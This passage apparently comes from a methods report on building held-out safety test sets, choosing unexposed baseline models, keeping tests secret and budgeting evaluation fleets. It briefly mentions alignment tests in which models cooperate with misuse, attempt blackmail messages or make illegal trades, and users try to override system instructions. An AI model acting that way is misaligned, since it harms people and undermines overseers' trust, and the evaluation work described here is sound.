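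To find out whether the exposed model does better on material related to its corpus, the developer also needs independent prompts of similar difficulty. Suppose writers who have never seen the corpus produce a second set of pairs, and 520 pass the same pilot. The developer groups the harmful prompts in both sets into bands by how often the four models answered safely, then randomly keeps the same number from each set in each band.

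| Safe answers in the pilot | Derived prompts | Independent prompts | Kept from each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| 25–49% | 110 | 140 | 110 |
| 50–74% | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 75% or more | 200 | 110 | 110 |
| Total | 540 | 520 | 450 |

If the exposed model later gives safe answers to 92% of the derived prompts and 81% of the independent ones, the gap is less likely to come from a difference in average difficulty. Something about the corpus or its sources probably helped the model on the derived prompts.

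The matching is only approximate because luck affects the pilot results. A prompt that looks hard after 20 answers may be of average difficulty, and the developer is more likely to have kept it because it looked hard. The developer should therefore run both matched sets on unexposed models that weren't in the pilot and use those scores as the baseline. If these models also score about the same on both sets, the match is good enough.

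The developer can build a third set, of corpus-derived prompts, by putting a random sample of the training groups through the same steps. This set needs no matching because the developer chose at random which groups to withhold, so prompts from training groups and withheld groups should be equally hard on average. If the exposed model does better on prompts from the training groups by more than chance would explain, it gained something specific to those groups.

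### Keeping the grader independent

New prompts are less useful if the model that judges the answers also shaped the training. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to select preference pairs for training and to decide whether the trained models' answers were harmful. If GPT-4o-mini misclassifies a certain style of harmful answer as safe, training could encourage that style and the test would miss it. The researchers compared its judgments with human annotations on 200 answers, including some from the trained models, and found 93% agreement. This comparison would probably have revealed a large error of this kind, but it could have missed a small one.

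Plaut used two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini. He trained some models on data scored by Qwen and graded them with GPT-5 mini, and did the reverse for the others, so a model that had only learned one judge's quirks would benefit little from them in the test. He also trained on only 72 of the 144 tasks and tested on the rest.

But both judges followed the same instructions and saw the same lists of risks, so a flaw in either would have affected both training and testing. One model, Qwen 3 8B, also simulated the tools throughout. A more independent design would use a different judge with instructions written by different people, and a different simulator if the test needs one.

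Using two judges for the test itself also helps, though their scores may not be comparable. Domingues and colleagues use an open model from Meta and a closed one from OpenAI. For each judge, they calculate how much a model's behaviour changed during fine-tuning, then average the two changes. If one judge is consistently stricter, much of that strictness cancels out because the same judge scored the model before and after. People should still grade a sample of answers, with extra borderline cases, where judges disagree most.

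### Secrecy, sharing and retirement

Before testing the exposed model, the developer freezes the prompts, labels, grading instructions and scoring rules. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, so that outsiders can later confirm that the test stayed the same.

The developer then divides the pairs into a practice set, which the training team can use freely, and a hidden set for final results. MLCommons, an industry consortium, also separates practice prompts from hidden ones in its AILuminate safety benchmark. Each group should stay within one set, or the practice set will reveal what is in the hidden one. In the invented example, the 350 hidden pairs come from 230 groups. If results within a group are moderately similar (ρ = 0.5 in the formula given earlier), the margin of error around a score of 80%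 is nearly 5 points.

Enforcing secrecy with technical controls is safer than relying on trust. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep hidden test data away from their AI agents, and the agents' instructions never mentioned the hidden benchmark. A company can similarly limit access to the hidden set to a separate evaluation team. The pilot could also leak the set, because sending hidden prompts to another company's model discloses them to that company.

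Every file should contain a canary string. If a model can complete the string after seeing its first half, it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. If it can't, it may still have trained on the prompts.

Keeping the prompts secret makes results harder to check, because outsiders can't tell whether the prompts are realistic, whether the labels are sensible, or whether the developer dropped prompts that made its model look bad. Publishing everything solves those problems but lets anyone train on the test or, as with the article questions in *Alignment Pretraining*, on documents written from it.

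A reasonable compromise is to publish the procedure, the counts at every step, the judge's instructions and the practice set with its cards. The hidden cards should stay private, because someone could use them to write near-duplicates of the hidden prompts without seeing the prompts themselves. An outside organisation can hold a copy of the hidden set, inspect the labels and rerun the test. The developer can publish the hidden prompts after retiring them, and readers can check them against the original hash.

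If a prompt leaks, or if anyone uses the model's failures on it to write training data, the developer should retire its whole group, since the other prompts in the group test the same lesson. The developer should also replace the set after using it for a preset number of decisions, because a test becomes less reliable with reuse. It should also do so when most current models pass. A set on which every model scores above 90% may still reveal that a model has got worse, but it can't show much improvement.

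Replacements must come from withheld groups that nobody has used yet. A developer who expects to test several generations of models should therefore withhold more groups than the first test needs and save the extras for later tests. Those groups must also stay out of every later training run, so each new version of the corpus needs the same record of which groups are withheld.

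## Choosing models that never saw the corpus, and what a fleet costs

A developer with a held-out prompt set still has to choose which other models to test on it. To measure the effect of the safety corpus, the developer needs a baseline model that is as similar as possible to the exposed model but wasn't trained on the corpus. Such a close copy adds little when the developer wants to know how models in general handle the prompts, which requires a varied set of models.

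There are five kinds of unexposed model to choose from:

| Unexposed model | What its difference from the exposed model includes | Cost of obtaining it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before safety training | Everything in the later training | None, if the developer kept it |
| A copy post-trained without the corpus | The corpus, plus chance differences between training runs | Minutes to hundreds of GPU-hours for a small model |
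| A copy pretrained without the corpus | The same, plus anything the corpus taught during pretraining | About 20,000 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters |
| A model older than the corpus | The corpus and every other change between the two models | None beyond running it |
| Another developer's model | The corpus and every difference between the developers' methods | None beyond running it |

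### Earlier versions and copies

The cheapest baseline is a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from before its safety training. But comparing it with the final model measures the effect of all later training, not just the corpus, as with the successive versions of Olmo 3 described earlier. Kaplan (2026) handled a similar problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice. Kaplan trained some copies on subtly harmful advice and others only on correct advice, and the harmful advice changed the models' behaviour far more. The correct-advice copies showed how much of the change came from fine-tuning of any kind. A developer can likewise give a second copy of the checkpoint the same amount of training on ordinary data.

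A checkpoint may also lack abilities that the exposed model has, such as reasoning before it answers. With reasoning off, one of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, gave steadily worse answers as the share of harmful advice in its training data grew. When it reasoned first, its answers looked no worse than those of the copy trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. A developer who compares a reasoning model with a checkpoint that can't reason could therefore mistake the effect of reasoning for the effect of the corpus. Testing the exposed model with reasoning on and off helps to separate the two effects.

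Post-training a copy without the corpus gives a cleaner comparison. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's open base model Llama 2 7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations. The resulting model had a harmfulness score of 63.33%, while a copy that also trained on about 7,700 safety examples scored 3.33%. Both copies had the same pretraining and ordinary conversations, so the safety examples account for nearly all of the 60-point difference.

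That is the effect of adding safety data to a model that had no other safety training. Leaving out one of five safety datasets might change the model much less, for the same reason that removing one of forty lock-picking requests would. The developer should also replace the missing examples with ordinary ones, as Lu and colleagues did.

A copy pretrained without the corpus is necessary only if the pretraining data included the corpus or text derived from it. Such a copy is expensive, and it can differ from the original model in unintended ways. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on alignment documents throughout got 74% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 85% for the unfiltered model. The researchers suspect that reshuffling the training data contributed to such differences. A model that is worse at answering multiple-choice questions might also score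 differently on a multiple-choice safety test. In this case, though, confusion would have pushed the misalignment score towards 50%, and the score fell far below that.

### Older models and other developers' models

An older model is the least likely to have seen the corpus, but it is a poor baseline, as the post-trained models in *Alignment Pretraining* show. The table gives the apparent benefit of the alignment documents on the textbook questions, in percentage points, for each baseline model.

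| Baseline | No system prompt | System prompt asks for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered copy | 20 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33 | 8 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 2 | −3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2 | 3 |

With the matched copy as the comparison model, the estimate hardly depends on the system prompt. With Llama 2, it falls from 33 points to 8 when the prompt asks the model to be harmless, because Llama 2 responds much more strongly to that request. With the Olmo models, the documents appear to have had almost no effect.

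Older models and other developers' models are still useful as test subjects and for piloting the prompts. A developer who also uses one as a baseline should choose it in advance, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever model makes the corpus look best.

### Checking that a model is unexposed

The simplest check is whether the model is older than the corpus. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so it can't have trained on alignment documents that newer models generated. But a corpus may contain older material, such as logged conversations or prompts from an earlier benchmark. So the developer should compare the model's training cutoff with the date of the oldest source behind each test prompt, and check when both pretraining and post-training ended.

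A date is useful only if the model stays the same. Kaplan describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Downloaded weights can't change this way. If a model is available only through an API, the developer should use a dated version where the provider offers one and record when each test ran.

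If a model's training data are public, the developer can search them for the safety corpus with the methods used to remove near-duplicates from a prompt set. These searches often reveal shared safety data. *Alignment Pretraining* reused the Olmo 3 mixture for post-training, and 110,295 of the fine-tuning examples in that mixture come from CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. If the safety corpus were WildJailbreak, Olmo 3 and every post-trained model in the study would count as exposed, even though different organisations trained them.

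#### Membership inference

When the training data are private, researchers can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether it trained on a particular item. According to *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), the usual clue is that models tend to predict text they trained on more confidently than unfamiliar text. The paper explains that this clue is weak for large language models because they train on so much text that items inside and outside their training data overlap heavily in style and content.

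According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), the signal from a single item also weakens as models get larger and make fewer passes over their data. Newer methods therefore pool the signals from a whole dataset. Suppose corpus items score a tenth of a standard deviation higher for familiarity, on average, than comparable unseen items. In a single pair, the corpus item would score higher only 53% of the time, which is nearly useless. Averaged over 1,000 items of each kind, the difference would be 2.2 times its standard error, which is enough to notice.

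Pooling requires unseen items from the same source. The withheld tenth of the corpus is ideal if the developer has never published it. Benchmarks from elsewhere are a bad substitute, since a model could assign higher probabilities to one set just because of its subject or style. Many APIs also don't return the probabilities these methods use. A positive result is good evidence of exposure, but a negative one may only mean the signal was too weak.

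#### Indirect exposure

A model can also learn from a corpus without training on any of its text. In the safety examples that Hsiung and colleagues used, for example, the harmful prompts came from the public dataset BeaverTails, but the answers came from Llama 2 Chat, Meta's safety-trained version of the model. The copy learned to refuse by imitating a model that had trained on Meta's safety data, but a search of the copy's fine-tuning examples for that data might find none of it.

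Training a model on another assistant's answers may pass on some of that assistant's safety training. Chen and colleagues guarded against this when their AI agents fine-tuned small models. A monitor read each training program and approved it only if the data did not come from the agent itself, any frontier model or any model larger than the one being trained. The same rule would help keep another assistant's safety training out of an unexposed copy.

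A model's output can resemble the corpus even if the model never trained on it. Two of the six models that wrote the documents for *Alignment Pretraining* belong to the Olmo 3 family, and Olmo 3 7B is one of the public models in the comparison. It may share tendencies with the larger Olmo 3 models that wrote the documents, including in its answers about how an AI should act. A fleet should include some models from families that did not generate any of the corpus.

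Because these checks differ so much in strength, the developer should record the reason for calling each model unexposed. "Trained before the oldest source" is a much stronger reason than "no known exposure". If the two groups of models behave differently on the corpus-derived prompts but not on the independent ones, hidden exposure may be why.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged tests

The best precedent for running one developer's private tests on another's models is from June and early July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) published its results for the same two Claude models on the same day.

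Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following system instructions when a user tried to override them. Both companies warned against treating the results as precise comparisons, partly because of how they built the tests.

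Some of OpenAI's prompts came from people looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed those conversations word for word with Claude. OpenAI acknowledges that Claude's good result was to be expected, since the attacks targeted OpenAI's models. Anthropic had the reverse problem because it had designed its blackmail scenario and similar tests around Claude's known weaknesses.

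Selecting prompts this way makes the home developer's model look worse, while training on the failures that the tests reveal would make it look better. The home model could therefore score better or worse than another developer's model even if the two were equally safe. Choosing prompts with a pilot on models that won't appear in the final comparison avoids the selection bias, and the held-out split addresses the bias from training.

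The software around the models also caused problems. Bowman and colleagues ran most of their tests in a text-only framework that Anthropic had optimised for Claude. The tested models had to write their tool calls in the conversation between special tags instead of using OpenAI's own tool-calling system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and then ending their turn without calling it.

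A 6% error rate is large enough to distort a comparison. If a model tries to send a blackmail message but gets the format wrong, a grader looking for a sent message may record good behaviour. The framework also failed to preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which could have hurt reasoning models in particular. Anthropic could not use tests that require reading a model's hidden reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools did not support that model's API.

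Grading was another source of error. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for the automated grader's mistakes. A developer adding an unfamiliar model to a fleet should therefore start with a small trial, read the transcripts, and count formatting and grading errors separately from safety failures.

OpenAI called the tests straightforward to run overall, but Bowman and colleagues said that close coordination takes a lot of logistical work. They expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing and think releasing test materials openly is easier to scale. An outside evaluator with access to several developers' models could run a hidden test set without publishing it or negotiating repeatedly.

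### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the exposed model misbehaves on 20% of prompts and the unexposed model on 30%. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test would find a statistically significant difference in 80% of repetitions. If each model answers a separate random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

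Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. With rates of 20% and 30%, this works out as

7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Smaller differences take many more prompts to detect. Telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,090 prompts per model. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can do this calculation, or simulate it when the same prompts tend to be hard for both models.

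The four-cell comparison needs more prompts, because it compares two gains and each gain comes from two uncertain scores. If all four rates are near 25% and the cells are independent, detecting a 10-point difference between the gains takes

7.85 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.10² ≈ 590

prompts per cell. A prompt set that is large enough to show that the corpus helped may therefore be much too small to show whether the help was tied to the corpus.

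#### Giving both models the same prompts

The developer can reduce these numbers by giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference on each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because models tend to find the same questions hard. Comparing them prompt by prompt removes the part of the noise that comes from the choice of prompts:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

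If both models answer the same prompts and the correlation between their results is 0.5, telling 20% from 30% takes about 147 prompts instead of 290. The four-cell comparison takes about 295 per set instead of 590. (Miller's worked example at this correlation gives a one-third reduction in variance, but the formula gives a half.) With 145 prompts, the size of Young's new set, the chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% is nearly 80% if both models answer the same prompts, but only about 50% with separate samples.

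Young compared guard models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models disagree. Suppose the exposed model misbehaves on 60 of 300 prompts and the unexposed one on 90, with 45 prompts in common. The exposed model then does worse on 15 prompts and better on 45. The test statistic is

(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 15

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the models' failures were unrelated, both models would fail on only about 18 of the same prompts, and the statistic would be 7.9. The scores are the same in both cases, but the evidence is stronger when the models fail on many of the same prompts.

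#### Related prompts and several comparisons

Near-duplicate prompts increase the number a test needs. If the prompts come in groups of four and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs 725 prompts instead of 290. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

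Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions about self-interest but treated only the 30 questions as independent units. The 350 hidden pairs in the earlier invented example count as about 280 independent pairs. This is slightly too few to distinguish 20% from 30% if the two models answer separate samples of prompts, but more than enough if they answer the same prompts.

A larger fleet also creates more chances for a false alarm. Young's ten guard models allow 45 pairwise comparisons, so Young divided the 5% significance threshold by 45. At that threshold, telling 20% from 30% takes about 620 prompts per model with separate samples. If the developer decides beforehand to compare the exposed model with only four baselines, the number of prompts per model falls to about 410.

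#### Repeated answers and repeated training

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so asking more than once also reduces noise, but the benefit soon shrinks. Miller works through a simple case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. The variance with K answers per prompt is then (1 + 2/K)/3 of the variance with one. Two answers cut it by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

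The insider-trading test described earlier had 201 wordings, including the original, and ran each one 100 times. That is 20,100 answers per model, or 160,800 for the eight models. It measured how often each wording led to an illegal trade, which requires many runs per wording. For an overall average, about 590 different prompts answered once each would have been as precise under Miller's assumptions, and would also have covered more than one scenario.

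Miller advises against making a model's answers less random in order to run fewer repeats. Doing so changes the behaviour the developer wants to measure, and can increase the part of the variance that repeats can't remove. In one of his examples, that part triples.

Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples of answers from the same model as if they came from different models. The difference should be about zero, and its size shows how much apparent change is noise. Kaplan also found that more of the noise came from the tested models than from the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

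Testing with more prompts cannot correct for chance differences between training runs. Suppose misbehaviour rates vary across repeated runs of the same training recipe with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between one exposed copy and one unexposed copy has a margin of error of about 8 points from training variation alone. With three copies of each, the margin falls to about 5 points. Chen and colleagues trained models with three random seeds for each method that human researchers proposed.

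### What the work costs

Pretraining a copy of a model costs far more than fine-tuning one. In Chen and colleagues' study, whose main models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning a copy took about half an hour on one H200, a data-centre GPU. Even at $4 an hour, that would cost only about $2. For a pretrained copy, *Alignment Pretraining* estimates 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000 at an assumed price of $1.75 an hour. At the same rate of about 36 GPU-hours per billion tokens, fine-tuning on that paper's 4 billion tokens of example conversations would take about 145 GPU-hours and cost about $250.

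Training cost rises roughly in proportion to model size if the amount of text stays the same. At that rate, pretraining a copy with 70 billion parameters would cost about $350,000, and larger models usually train on more text, which raises the cost further. For the largest models, retraining from scratch just to supply a baseline is unrealistic.

Answers are cheap by comparison. Suppose an API charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A model that reads 500 tokens and writes 500 then costs 0.9 cents per answer, and a judge that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 200 costs another 0.75 cents. If we round the total up to 2 cents, 20,100 graded answers cost about $400. A model that first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning adds 7.5 cents per answer, which makes it several times as expensive to test.

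Long conversations cost more because the model usually rereads the whole conversation so far before each turn. Anthropic's automated audits of OpenAI's models used about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, with an auditor and the tested model alternating turns. At 250 tokens a turn, the tested model reads 64,000 tokens over a 32-turn conversation and 400,000 over an 80-turn one. Running that many conversations on each model would cost about $1,200 per model at the assumed prices, including the auditor and judge but before any discount for reread tokens.

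Checking whether the wording around the prompts matters can take more responses than the main test. Young collected 14,450 responses by giving 1,445 prompts to ten guard models, and another 50,575 by testing five of those models with seven instruction formats each. All of this ran on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU, so the main expense of a large test of small models may be staff time.

Chen and colleagues paid experienced researchers $150 an hour. If two reviewers each spend two minutes per prompt, reviewing 1,000 prompts takes about 67 hours of their combined time and costs $10,000 at that rate. That is more than the cost of grading 400,000 short answers at the assumed prices. Less specialised reviewers may charge less, but some prompts need expert judgement.

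#### Three fleets

The following illustrative budgets use the prices above and a set of 1,200 prompts, made up of 300 corpus-derived prompts, 300 independent prompts, and a harmless counterpart for each. That is enough for the four-cell comparison if the models' results correlate at 0.5 and the prompts are nearly independent of one another.

- The small fleet has the exposed model, a checkpoint from before its safety training, one copy post-trained without the corpus and one model from another developer. Each answers every prompt once.
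- The medium fleet has three exposed and three unexposed post-trained copies, the checkpoint, an older model and four models from other developers. Each answers every prompt four times.
- The large fleet adds three copies pretrained with the corpus, three pretrained without it and two more models from other developers. It also includes long automated audits of every model.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
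|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Short answers | 4,800 | 57,600 | 96,000 |
| Training | $350 | $2,100 | $212,100 |
| Short answers and grading | $100 | $1,150 | $1,900 |
| Long audits | None | None | $24,000 |
| Human work | $5,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost to build and run once | $5,450 | $18,250 | $298,000 |
| Upkeep per year | $3,600 | $14,400 | $72,000 |

The training figures are based on 200 GPU-hours for each post-trained copy with 7 billion parameters. Setting up the models and checking a sample of grades takes 33, 100 and 400 hours of human work for the three fleets. Writing and reviewing the prompts costs extra, but the same amount for each fleet.

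The upkeep estimates use 2, 8 or 40 hours of work a month, which are guesses and depend on how often models and prompts change. Someone has to replace models that providers withdraw, repair the software when an API changes, add new models and check whether any model has since been trained on the corpus. Rerunning the short tests costs little in computing, so the work of maintaining the fleet is a better reason to keep it small than the price of the models' answers.

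The medium fleet is probably the best value for a developer who can post-train copies of a small model. It costs only about $13,000 more than the small fleet and lets the developer measure variation between training runs, which the small fleet can't do. The large fleet makes sense mainly when the corpus was part of pretraining.

### Spending less

Sharing most of the pretraining between copies saves the most compute. *Alignment Pretraining* did this by adding the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens. The table shows how much each approach reduced misaligned choices on the textbook questions after post-training, compared with the unfiltered model. The GPU-hours are estimated from the number of tokens each copy processes separately, before post-training.

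| When the model read the documents | GPU-hours per separate copy | Reduction, no system prompt | Reduction, system prompt asks for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | About 20,000 | 20 points | 24 points |
| Midtraining only | About 1,800 | 8 points | 18 points |
| The final billion tokens | About 36 | 17 points | 23 points |

Adding the documents only in midtraining kept less than half of the effect without a system prompt and about three-quarters of it with one. The final-stage copies kept most of the effect in both cases, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Each approach had only one training run, so the ranking could be partly due to chance.

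Late-stage copies can show a developer whether a corpus can change behaviour, but the effect they measure differs slightly from that of training on it throughout pretraining. Replacing the six pretrained copies in the large fleet with six that branch off at midtraining would cut their cost from $210,000 to about $19,000, plus about $32,000 if no suitable checkpoint exists. The researchers reused a checkpoint from an earlier project for their unfiltered baseline. Copies that branch from one checkpoint share any peculiarities of its training, so they show only part of the variation between complete runs.

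For multiple-choice tests, the developer can read the probability the model assigns to each option instead of sampling repeated answers. Miller calculates that this reduces variance by two-thirds in the simple case above, as much as unlimited repeats would. The method requires access to those probabilities and doesn't work if the model reasons before choosing.

#### Sharing and predicting answers

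Developers can also share records of how models answered. *XSTest*, from the Stanford University laboratory AIMS, provides one for the XSTest prompt set, whose 450 prompts pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar-looking unsafe ones. AIMS took the responses of 81 models from an existing safety leaderboard. Reusing these 36,450 responses saves the roughly $730 it would cost to collect and grade them at the assumed prices and, more importantly, the work of setting up 81 models.

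A shared record is useful only if the test conditions match. The models in this record were tested without a system prompt, and adding one can change scores a great deal, as Llama 2's results show. XSTest is also public, so many of the models may have trained on its prompts. With a hidden test set, an outside evaluator could publish each model's result on each numbered prompt and keep the text private. Other researchers could then analyse the results, but only the evaluator could add models.

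Researchers can also estimate missing results from a model's other answers. AIMS used a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty z:

probability of a correct response = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

A model with an ability of 2 would have a 73% chance of answering correctly on a prompt with a difficulty of 1. AIMS fitted the formula to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the rest. On those held-out responses, the formula ranked a random correct response above a random incorrect one 89.9% of the time, almost as well as on the responses used for fitting (92.4%).

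This is a promising way to fill gaps in a record, but that is easier than testing a new model on a few prompts. AIMS withheld individual responses at random, so the formula was fitted to most of each model's answers and most models' answers to each prompt. AIMS also lists XSTest as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes well between the best models. A single ability score also can't fully describe a model that refuses too much, which would do well on the unsafe prompts and badly on the harmless ones.

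Predicted answers are a particularly bad substitute for real ones from the exposed model. The formula assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on its general ability and the prompt's general difficulty. But training on the corpus could make the exposed model better at corpus-derived prompts than its general ability would predict, which is the effect the developer wants to measure. The exposed model and its closest baselines should therefore answer every prompt. Other unexposed models could answer a random sample of, say, 150, and the formula could predict the rest, but their margins of error should still reflect the 150 answers they gave.
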